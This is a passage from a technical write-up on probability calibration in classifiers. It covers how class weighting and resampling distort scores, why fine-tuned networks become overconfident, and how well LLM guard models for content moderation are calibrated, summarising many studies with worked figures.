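so the best score has three times the true odds. If the classifier learns exactly this, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.818, 0.3 becomes 0.563 and 0.02 becomes 0.058. The order of the items is the same, but the second group is now above 0.5.

| Training | Scores | F1 at 0.5 | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.6, 0.3, 0.02 | 0.513 | 0.258 | 0 |
| Triple weight on positives | 0.818, 0.563, 0.058 | 0.553 | 0.311 | 0.101 |

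F1 ranks the weighted classifier first, while log-loss ranks the unweighted one first. Both classifiers have a refinement error of 0.258 because they sort the items into the same groups. The weighted classifier's additional loss of 0.053 is calibration error. It comes from the cut-offs between 0.02 and 0.058, between 0.3 and 0.563, and between 0.6 and 0.818, where the two classifiers make different decisions.

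For someone who considers the two errors equally bad, the classifier with the better F1 is clearly the worse choice. At a cut-off of 0.5 it makes 194 mistakes, while the unweighted classifier makes 114. Ferrer gives an identity that explains why F1 still prefers it:

1 − F1 = (FN + FP) / (P + L)

The weighted classifier makes more mistakes and labels 300 items positive instead of 100, which increases the denominator of F1. Its F1 is 194/434 = 0.447, compared with 114/234 = 0.487 for the other classifier.

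The weighted classifier's wrong scores also cause trouble at other cut-offs, and F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't measure this. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off is 0.05. At that cut-off, the unweighted classifier misses 14 positives and raises 180 false alarms, for a total penalty of 19 × 14 + 180 = 446. The weighted classifier's lowest score is 0.058, so it labels everything positive and raises 866 false alarms, for a total penalty of 866.

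### What weighting and resampling do in practice

The tripled odds are an instance of a general formula. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), Caplin, Martin and Marx derive it for any class weight and test it on a deep network that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Fewer than 2% of the 112,120 X-rays in their data were positive. They trained the network with positives weighted equally with negatives, 9 times as heavily and 99 times as heavily. Only equal weights produced calibrated scores, and the other two sets of scores were too high by about as much as the formula predicts. With a weight of 99, an X-ray with a 2% chance of showing pneumonia should get a score of 0.67. Because the developer knows the weight *w*, the distortion is easy to reverse:

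q = s / (s + w(1 − s))

This correction restored calibration in Caplin and colleagues' experiment, but they averaged the scores of several networks, which tends to reduce overconfidence. A single network may follow the formula less closely.

Resampling has a similar effect because it changes how common positives are in the training data. Undersampling discards negatives at random, and oversampling duplicates positives. SMOTE, a widely used variant of oversampling, creates artificial positives between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. Developers usually resample until the classes are equal in size, which multiplies the odds of a positive by about 4 if 20% of the original items are positive and by 99 if 1% are.

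Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured how much balancing the training data distorts a model's estimates of the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. About a fifth of the tumours in their training data were malignant, so balancing should raise the logits by about ln 4.2 = 1.44. The observed shift was between 1.32 and 1.50, depending on the method. AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without balancing, so the balanced models were no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

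Resampling can also harm the probabilities of more complex models. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of clinical prediction models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling did not improve AUC overall, and it raised the typical Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. For a neural network that predicts diabetes from survey answers, the Brier score rose from 0.098 on the original data to between 0.160 and 0.183 after resampling. Since 13.9% of the respondents had diabetes, predicting a probability of 0.139 for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.120. The network's probabilities after resampling were worse than that constant prediction, although its AUC was still at least 0.80.

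Neither of these studies reports F1, but Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, does. Liu tested two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets and averaged the results:

| Training | F1 at 0.5 | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.530 | 0.111 | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.533 | 0.113 | 0.058 |
| Oversampling | 0.545 | 0.114 | 0.064 |
| SMOTE | 0.546 | 0.114 | 0.061 |
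| Undersampling | 0.555 | 0.177 | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.511 | 0.108 | 0.021 |

Ranking the methods by F1 puts the one with the worst Brier score first and the one with the best Brier score last. The undersampling figure partly reflects one extreme dataset, where removing negatives left only about 50 training items. Without that dataset, undersampling still roughly doubled ECE, from 0.06 to 0.13.

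Class weights did little harm here compared with the X-ray experiment. A likely reason is that four of the five datasets were only mildly imbalanced, so the weights were small. The random forests also grew their trees until nearly every final branch held items of one class, so weights could change little there. Liu concludes instead that the damage comes from altering the data and not from changing the balance of the loss. That seems doubtful, because training on three copies of each positive is almost the same as giving it triple weight, and oversampling and class weights produced similar results.

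Studies of resampling rarely check for this damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 empirical studies, mostly of SMOTE and related methods, and none reported a calibration measure. In the paper's own benchmark, SMOTE raised the Brier score in 470 of 636 comparisons.

### Moving the cut-off instead

In the 1,000-item example, the weighted classifier at a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same labels as the unweighted one at 0.25. The developer could have lowered the unweighted classifier's cut-off to get the higher F1 and kept the log-loss of 0.258. Van den Goorbergh et al., Andersen et al. and Intharah et al. argue against resampling because moving the cut-off shifts the labels in the same way without changing the probabilities.

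In the ovarian tumour study, balancing the training data and lowering the cut-off had similar effects. At a cut-off of 0.5, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. With balanced training data, or with the cut-off lowered to 0.192 (the share of malignant tumours in the training data), the models detected 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign ones. The test set had 140 malignant tumours among 674, so either change raises F1 from about 0.42 to about 0.55.

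This equivalence is exact only if weighting changes the items' scores but not their order. In practice, different training could change the order, and there are arguments both ways about whether the new order would be better. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues argue that a classifier trained without weights can fall short of the best F1 even after its cut-off is moved. Their reasoning applies to any class of model, including simple ones that cannot fit the true probabilities everywhere. Training with the right weights can help such a model fit well where it matters for F1. Ye and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns scores that order the items correctly.

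*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) finds the opposite for deep networks. Training without weights and adjusting the scores afterward gave a lower weighted loss than training with weights, both for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and for a standard image-classification task. In the X-ray task, with a weight of 99 on pneumonia, this held in all five runs and after every pass through the training data. The researchers explain that a heavy weight pushes most scores close to 1, so the network gains little from learning to tell moderately likely cases apart. For instance, true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 would lead to scores of 0.96 and 0.99. This is good evidence against very heavy weights, but the study did not measure F1.

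Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, did, on 45 classification tasks, 30 of them artificial. Compared with plain training and a cut-off of 0.5, tuning the cut-off on validation data raised F1 by 0.059 on average. Class weights plus tuning raised it by 0.055, and SMOTE plus tuning by 0.076. SMOTE therefore seems to add something, but the average hides a large difference between models:

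| Model | Gain in F1: tuned cut-off | Gain in F1: SMOTE and tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

For three of the four models, SMOTE was worse than tuning the cut-off alone. Its average advantage came entirely from the neural network, which suggests that resampling helped that network learn a better ordering. The claim that moving the cut-off always gives the same F1 as resampling is therefore too strong. It is unclear whether the exception extends to large fine-tuned language models, because Musayev's network and many of the real datasets were small.

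If resampling improves the ordering, a developer can still recalibrate the scores afterwards. In Liu's experiments, recalibrating SMOTE models reduced their ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, but it also reduced their F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 from 0.546 to 0.511. The half-of-F1 theorem gives reason to expect this drop, because 0.5 is usually too high a cut-off once the scores are calibrated. However, Intharah and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

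The theorem also helps explain why Musayev found almost no correlation (−0.09) between calibration error and the gain from tuning the cut-off. He had expected poorly calibrated models to gain most. The calibrated classifier in the 1,000-item example has an ECE of 0 and still gains 0.04 in F1 when its cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.25. A low F1 at the default cut-off is therefore not evidence that a model's probabilities are poor.

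When two models are compared by F1 at a cut-off of 0.5, the result depends partly on how high each model's scores tend to be. Tuning each model's cut-off on validation data removes most of that effect if the data contains enough positives. In Musayev's tasks, the gain from tuning peaked at 0.120 when there were 15 to 40 negatives per positive and fell to 0.045 when there were more than 100, probably because the validation data then had too few positives to choose a reliable cut-off.

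## Why do fine-tuned neural classifiers become overconfident?

A fine-tuned network becomes overconfident mainly because training continues after it labels nearly all its training items correctly. Larger logits still lower the training loss, so the scores keep moving towards 0 and 1. Scores on new items also become more extreme, including those on items the network gets wrong. The effect tends to be strongest when training goes over a small set of examples many times. Fine-tuning doesn't always cause overconfidence. Errors in the training labels can make a classifier underconfident instead, and some kinds of further training improve calibration.

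### Training keeps stretching the logits

Suppose a network gives every positive training item a logit above 0 and every negative one a logit below 0. An item whose logit has size *m* then has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)). Multiplying all the logits by a number *c* above 1 lowers this to ln(1 + e^(−cm)), so scaling up the logits always reduces the training loss, however large they already are. The network can do this without learning anything new about the texts, by multiplying the weights and the constant in its last layer by *c*.

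The growth slows because the slope of the loss with respect to a positive item's logit, s − 1, approaches zero as the logit rises. It is −0.12 at a logit of 2, −0.018 at 4 and −0.0025 at 6. But as long as every training item is classified correctly, nothing in the loss pushes the logits back towards zero.

New items pass through the same layer, so their logits grow too. Suppose that every training item has a logit of size 2*c* on the correct side. Held-out items have logits of the same size, but only 90% of them are on the correct side. Then

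training loss = ln(1 + e^(−2c))

held-out log-loss = 0.9 ln(1 + e^(−2c)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(2c)) = ln(1 + e^(−2c)) + 0.2c

| Stretch *c* | Confidence | Training loss | Held-out log-loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 90% |

The labels don't change from row to row, so F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't either. Held-out log-loss nearly doubles, and at *c* = 3 almost all of it comes from the mislabelled tenth of the items. Some stretching is useful, though. Held-out log-loss falls from 0.413 at *c* = 0.5 until *c* reaches 1.1, where the confidence is 0.9 and matches the accuracy. The two losses move in opposite directions only after that point.

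Berta and colleagues point out that a well-separated training set forces a network to be very confident, because lower confidence would be poorly calibrated on the training items. If the network labels all of them correctly, a confidence of 0.9 is too low, even though it would be right for held-out items with 90% accuracy. If the network still mislabelled a tenth of its training items, the held-out formula above would also apply to the training loss, and training would stop stretching the logits at c = 1.1. In this example, overconfidence comes entirely from the gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy.

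This also helps explain why large models that see their training data only once are often fairly well calibrated. Each batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on it behaves like a held-out loss, and overconfidence raises it. Berta and colleagues note that fine-tuning often makes many passes over the same data, which brings overconfidence back. Class weights distort scores differently, by adding roughly the same amount to every logit.

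### Confidence and expertise in a simple model

Berta and colleagues work out the condition for calibration exactly in a model with two normal distributions. Each item is a list of numbers, *x*. Positive items have mean μ and negative items have mean −μ, the two classes are equally common, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ. The true probability that an item is positive is then the sigmoid of w\*ᵀx, where w\* = 2Σ⁻¹μ are the ideal weights. A linear classifier with weights *w* uses the sigmoid of wᵀx instead. Two numbers describe it:

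confidence level = √(wᵀΣw)

expertise level = wᵀΣw\* / √(wᵀΣw)

The confidence level is the norm of the weight vector, adjusted for how much the features vary, and it equals the standard deviation of the logit within each class. The expertise level measures how well the weights align with the ideal ones, and it alone determines the error rate, Φ(−expertise/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The classifier is calibrated when its confidence level equals its expertise level.

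To see why, consider how the logit *z* is distributed. Among positive items it has mean wᵀμ, among negative items it has mean −wᵀμ, and in both classes its variance is wᵀΣw. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities gives the true log-odds that an item with logit *z* is positive:

true log-odds = 2(wᵀμ)z / (wᵀΣw) = (expertise / confidence) × z

The logit equals the true log-odds only if the classifier's expertise level and confidence level are equal. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy has an expertise level of 2.56. If training has raised its confidence level to 5.13, every logit is twice as large as it should be, and only 88% of the items scored 0.98 are positive.

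Multiplying the weights by *c* multiplies the confidence level by *c* but leaves the expertise level unchanged, because *c* cancels out, so the two levels can differ. Temperature scaling can therefore remove all of the calibration error in this model. The logits of a real network may not follow two normal curves, so temperature scaling may leave some error there.

Berta and colleagues studied which penalty on large weights in logistic regression gives the lowest calibration error and which gives the lowest refinement error. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error is lowest under a stronger penalty than refinement error is, in almost all the cases they examined. Weakening the penalty beyond that point improves the separation of the classes but makes the classifier overconfident, which is the pattern they see in image recognition. But when a few informative features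 are hidden among many poor ones, as may happen in genomics, refinement error is lowest under a stronger penalty than calibration error is, so a classifier tuned for the best separation should tend to be underconfident.

### What earlier studies found

Neural networks were not always typically overconfident. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that they usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The smaller network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the larger network was more accurate but had an average confidence much higher than its accuracy.

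Guo and colleagues suggested the stretching mechanism as an explanation, in which a network that already classifies almost all its training items correctly lowers the loss further by becoming more confident. Their training curves fit this. At epoch 250, when they cut the size of the training steps tenfold, test error and test log-loss both fell sharply. Log-loss then began to rise while test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities were overfitting while its predicted labels were still becoming more accurate.

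They also varied weight decay, a penalty that limits how large the weights can grow. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty well past the point of best accuracy, which is what one would expect if large logits are the problem. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, but the researchers say they cannot claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

Fine-tuned language models were less overconfident than these results suggest. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. On test items from the same source as the training data, ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7%. The best-fitting temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39, so the logits were at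 most about 39% too large. On two of the tasks, BERT and RoBERTa were both more accurate and better calibrated than two much smaller networks without pretraining.

The amount of training data is probably part of the explanation. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set for the sentence-continuation task holds 73,546 examples. Even a large network may not separate that many perfectly in a few passes. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of language model, each in a smaller and a larger version. On familiar data, the larger versions were clearly better calibrated on the sentence-continuation task but slightly worse on the other tasks, so size alone is a poor guide to calibration.

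Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Some of the newest designs at the time, such as the Vision Transformer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so more accurate networks were not generally more overconfident. Within most families, though, larger models had a slightly higher calibration error. In one family, longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated, while increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million had no consistent effect on calibration. Neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, so the researchers suspect that network design matters.

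### Many passes over few examples

The stretching should be stronger with hundreds of labelled examples, which is often all developers have, than with tens of thousands. Khan and Misri (2026) tested this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* using Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with named answers, then gives each answer a probability. A language model wrote and labelled all 2,818 training rows and 1,065 held-out items.

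Laya's standard recipe makes four passes over the training data. With 143 rows this amounts to only 12 updates of the network's weights, compared with 160 for the full set. Khan and Misri wanted to know whether small training sets do worse because they have fewer examples or because they get fewer updates, so they also trained on the small sets for about 160 updates. The runs below share one random seed:

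| Rows | Passes | Updates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 5.3% |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 7.2% |

With 143 rows, the extra updates raised accuracy by 1.9 points and tripled ECE. The gain in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.145), since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the two runs were equally accurate. With 564 rows, the gain was again 1.9 points, less than the difference between two ordinary runs with different seeds. A developer who chose between these runs by accuracy would pick the longer ones, even though their accuracy gain may not be real and their calibration is clearly worse.

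In the three runs with about 160 updates, ECE falls from 20.6% to 13.1% to 7.2% as the number of rows rises from 143 to 2,818. The number of updates alone therefore doesn't explain the poor calibration. Repeating the same few examples is a better explanation, as the stretching argument predicts.

Each of the longer runs was done only once, and the paper doesn't report whether they were overconfident or underconfident. ECE can't distinguish the two. Overconfidence is much more likely, because average confidence was already 4.8 points above accuracy after four passes on 143 rows.

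Laya's training program also sets aside a tenth of the rows and fits temperatures on them at the end. With 143 rows, this leaves 14 items, divided among several types of question. If the network happens to get every item of one type right, the best-fitting temperature will stretch the logits even further, for the same reason that training does. Both runs on 143 rows had this problem, so it doesn't explain the whole difference between them, but it may have worsened the longer run's result.

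Simpler models can be miscalibrated too. Khan and Misri trained a simple classifier on the same rows, using counts of words and letter sequences. Its ECE was 12.3% with 143 rows and 15.9% with all of them, higher than Laya's after four passes.

### Errors in the training labels

Wrong training labels can instead make a classifier underconfident. Suppose that a fifth of the labels in a binary training set are wrong at random. Among training items that look clearly positive, only 80% have a positive label. As long as the network doesn't memorise individual items, its loss on this group is lowest at a score of 0.8, which is a logit of 1.39. Larger logits would raise the loss, so training stops increasing them. If the test labels are correct, nearly all such items are positive, and a score of 0.8 is too low.

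Khan and Misri deliberately replaced some of the labels in Laya's full training set and tested each network on unaltered labels. In one run they always replaced an answer with the wrong answer that the networks most often confused it with:

| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
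| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, most confusable answer | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

Every network with added label noise was underconfident, whereas the network without it was overconfident. ECE does not show this change at 10% noise, where it is almost the same as with no added noise.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this happened during training, because the items used to fit the temperatures came from the same altered data. About the same share of them had wrong labels, and fitting to them would lower any network's confidence. The result may also depend on stopping training after four passes. Large networks can memorise even arbitrary labels, and a network that had memorised the wrong ones would separate the training set perfectly, so its logits could start growing again.

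Errors in the test labels, by contrast, make a classifier look more overconfident than it is. In the Laya study, a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the held-out labels. Counting an answer as correct if it matched either label would raise accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%, removing only about one point of the 6.6-point gap.

Developers can also deliberately limit the stretching with label smoothing. It trains the network toward a probability such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1, so very large logits no longer lower the loss. When Desai and Durrett tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, ECE on familiar data rose from 1.8–2.7% to 6.1–10.0%. These networks were only slightly overconfident to begin with, so limiting their confidence could do little to improve calibration.

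### Items unlike the training data

A classifier can also become overconfident without any change to its weights if the items it receives become harder. In the model with two normal distributions, suppose that a classifier is perfectly calibrated with 90% accuracy, and that the distance between the two class means then halves. Its expertise level halves but its confidence level stays the same, so every logit is now twice as large as it should be. Accuracy falls to 74%, and only 75% of items scored 0.9 are positive.

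Desai and Durrett measured this by testing each fine-tuned network on a second dataset for the same task. For example, they fine-tuned networks to recognise paraphrases among questions from the website Quora, then tested them on Twitter posts. Across the three tasks, ECE was 1.8% to 2.7% on the original datasets and 3.6% to 12.6% on the new ones. The best-fitting temperatures for the new data ranged from 1.25 to 3.61, so in the worst case the logits were more than three times too large.

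The networks became less confident on unfamiliar items, but not by enough. RoBERTa's accuracy at choosing sentence continuations fell from 82% to 42% on a dataset designed to be difficult for such models. Since its ECE there was 11.9%, its average confidence can't have been higher than about 54%, compared with more than 80% on the familiar data. Label smoothing helped here, reducing the ECE to 2.1%. Whether limiting confidence improves calibration therefore depends on which items the classifier will be used on, which a developer may not know in advance.

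Xiao and colleagues also found that all five language models they tested were worse calibrated on unfamiliar data, though calibration worsened less in the larger versions than in the smaller ones. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration generally worsened as they corrupted images more heavily, for instance by blurring them, but it worsened more slowly in the newer designs.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less reliable on subjects outside the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught a language model facts about invented authors. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, and asked how confident it was in each answer. Standard fine-tuning worsened its Brier score on these questions by 14.7 points.

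Part of that increase reflects lower accuracy, which fell by 13.9 points on the same questions. But when the researchers took smaller training steps on batches with a high loss, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by only 2.6 points and the Brier score still worsened by 9.1. This suggests that much of the damage was to the model's confidence estimates. However, a confidence level that a model states in words is not a classifier's score, so stretched logits may not be the cause.

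### Fine-tuning that improves calibration

If more training always led to more overconfidence, instruction tuning should make calibration worse. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to follow requests. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared eight models before and after it. They asked each model to sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, without training it on the task. ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three:

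| Model | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23% → 34% | 0.074 → 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50% → 58% | 0.098 → 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62% → 65% | 0.220 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% → 62% | 0.173 → 0.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% → 30% | 0.157 → 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 44% | 0.380 → 0.448 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% → 64% | 0.396 → 0.329 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65% → 62% | 0.171 → 0.249 |

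The changes in accuracy don't explain the changes in ECE. Calibration worsened in three of the four models that became more accurate and in two of the four that became less accurate. Some of the differences, such as the one for Llama-3.2-1B, are small enough to be noise on 500 items, but the improvements in the two larger Qwen models are not.

These models had no last layer trained to choose among the 60 categories. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the whole generated answer as the confidence, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. A model that hasn't learned to answer in the requested form may also spread its probability over several phrasings and appear underconfident. Instruction tuning could reduce ECE by correcting this underconfidence, but the study can't confirm this because it doesn't report whether each model was overconfident or underconfident. The study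 is weak evidence about classifiers trained for one task, but it counts against a general rule that further training harms calibration.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for language models fine-tuned to generate text. The study tested 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, answering questions and mathematics) and 12 ways of computing a confidence score. Fine-tuning made the confidence scores less useful in 112 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and more useful in 104 (significant in 47). After fine-tuning, scores based on word probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while scores based on agreement between repeated answers tended towards underconfidence.

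The comparison with the original model is not entirely fair because that model had not yet learned the task, so the researchers also compared the models after one pass over the training data with the final versions. The scores became less useful in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those changes were significant. In a separate experiment with ten passes, a score could become much less useful from one pass to the next, dropping by up to 0.290 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

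*Confident in a Confidence Score* measured how well the confidence scores separate good outputs from bad ones. It calls this property calibration, but the property is closer to refinement. The drops therefore reflect changes in how the scores ranked the outputs, and no recalibration that preserves the ranking could undo them.

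## How far apart are F1 and calibration in deployed safety classifiers?

On most public safety datasets, the classifier with the best F1 has an expected calibration error (ECE) within about five points of the lowest. Rankings by F1 and log-loss can differ much more. In one test of five language models as content moderators, the two with the highest F1 had the two worst log-losses.

### How a guard model gives a score

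A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to read a user's prompt to a chatbot, alone or with the chatbot's reply, and answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To choose that word, it computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculate a score by applying the sigmoid function to the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, ignoring the other tokens. A logit of 5 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe" gives a score of 0.88.

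### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models. Six judge both prompts and replies, and three judge only replies. Seven of the twelve datasets contain prompts and four contain replies. The twelfth contains jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a chatbot's safety training, and the replies they produced. The researchers used the confidence version of ECE with 15 bins.

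On the seven ordinary prompt datasets, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, 14.4%, and the first version of Meta's Llama Guard had the highest, 28.5%. On replies, the averages ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The same model's calibration could also vary widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one prompt dataset and 33.8% on another.

On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had both the highest F1 (92.8%) and the lowest ECE (34.9%). The other five models had ECEs between 40.4% and 69.3%. Choosing by F1 would therefore have picked the best-calibrated model, though even that model was poorly calibrated.

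The study doesn't tabulate F1 for the ordinary datasets. It does give false-alarm and miss rates for three versions of Llama Guard, and F1 follows from these and the number of items in each class. Each cell below lists versions 1, 2 and 3 in order:

| Dataset | Unsafe items | F1 (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts* | | | |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 75 / 76 / 79 | 9.0 / 13.7 / 13.9 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 60 / 47 / 54 | 11.0 / 15.9 / 14.5 |
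| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 93 / 96 / 99 | 32.6 / 26.5 / 7.6 |
| Aegis | 65% | 74 / 72 / 72 | 29.6 / 34.7 / 33.4 |
| XSTest | 44% | 82 / 89 / 88 | 20.5 / 12.2 / 13.9 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 67 / 94 / 99 | 68.1 / 30.3 / 8.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 55 / 70 / 76 | 28.6 / 26.8 / 20.5 |
| *Replies* | | | |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 67 / 73 / 69 | 29.1 / 29.9 / 32.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 60 / 74 / 71 | 24.4 / 25.2 / 25.3 |
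| HarmBench | 45% | 63 / 78 / 81 | 23.2 / 24.9 / 27.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 17% | 48 / 67 / 71 | 14.2 / 12.8 / 11.1 |

On seven of the eleven datasets, the version with the best F1 also has the lowest ECE. On the other four, version 1 has both the lowest F1 and the lowest ECE. The two metrics disagree most clearly on the HarmBench replies, where version 3's F1 is 18 points higher than version 1's but its ECE is 4 points worse. On BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, the ECE of the version with the best F1 is less than one point above the lowest, which is too small a difference to mean much.

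### Are these ECE figures too high?

A later study casts some doubt on the size of these errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested Llama Guard 3 on three of the same datasets. Rounded to whole points, its F1 matches the values in the table on all three, but its ECE is only about half as high:

| Dataset | Wrong labels (from Liu and colleagues' rates) | ECE, Liu and colleagues | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
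|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.0% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| XSTest | 9.6% | 13.9% | 7.7% |

Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the model's error rate. Confidence is at most 1, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of items the model got wrong. The higher figures would require Llama Guard 3 to be underconfident on many items, but Liu and colleagues count it among the overconfident models.

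WildGuard's result on jailbreak prompts raises the same problem. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the labels can be wrong, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points of ECE would have to come from underconfidence. That is possible if many correct verdicts had scores near 0.5. Or the study may have computed its labels and confidences in slightly different ways. The study's rankings of models are probably more reliable than its absolute ECE values.

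### Ten small sets of replies

Liu and colleagues also grouped the replies to jailbreaks by the chatbot that wrote them, and found that F1 and ECE varied considerably between the ten groups. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on replies from Qwen to 37.3% on replies from Koala. They suggest that a guard trained on one chatbot's replies may be unreliable on another's.

But the groups contain only 33 to 69 replies each. If WildGuard were right on 85% of replies from every chatbot, chance alone would give its measured accuracy a standard deviation of 4.3 points in the largest group and 6.2 in the smallest. For an overconfident model, an error in measured accuracy changes ECE by almost the same amount. Across all ten groups, chance would therefore give ECE a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 7.9 for WildGuard's actual ECEs, so it could explain about 40% of the variance. Without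 Koala, the actual standard deviation is 5.2, about what chance alone would produce. The Koala result is too extreme to be chance, and much of the variation in the first Llama Guard's ECE, which ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, is also too large to be chance.

Small groups also tend to inflate ECE. MD-Judge, a guard for replies, had an ECE of 12.9% on all the jailbreak replies combined but at least 14.4% in each of the ten groups.

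In five of the ten groups, the guard with the best or joint-best F1 also had the lowest ECE. In four of the others, its ECE was within six points of the lowest, a gap that is hard to tell from chance with so few replies.

### A temperature from another dataset

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, whose safe prompts often resemble unsafe ones, and applied it to all the datasets. On prompts, the average ECE of the six models fell only from 21.1% to 20.5%, and that drop came from XSTest. On the other six prompt datasets, the average rose slightly, from 22.0% to 22.1%.

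The same approach worked better on replies, where average ECE fell from 21.3% to 19.8% and eight of nine models improved. The exception, MD-Judge, was not overconfident to begin with, so softening its scores raised its ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%.

A temperature fitted on similar data helped more. For the three Llama Guards on WildGuardMix, the researchers compared the XSTest temperature with one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data:

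| Average ECE, three Llama Guards | Original | XSTest temperature | WildGuardMix temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25.3% | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| Replies | 12.7% | 13.5% | 10.0% |

When no labelled examples are available, a developer can try contextual calibration. The developer gives the guard a blank message, records the probability of each verdict, and divides later probabilities by these values to remove the guard's built-in bias toward one verdict. This lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies, it worsened calibration for seven of the nine models. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change labels at a cut-off of 0.5, and the study doesn't report its effect on F1.

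### Newer guard models and log-loss

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, and reported log-loss as well as ECE. These are nine of them:

| Guard model | F1 (%) | ECE (%) | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3 | 11.8 | 0.35 |
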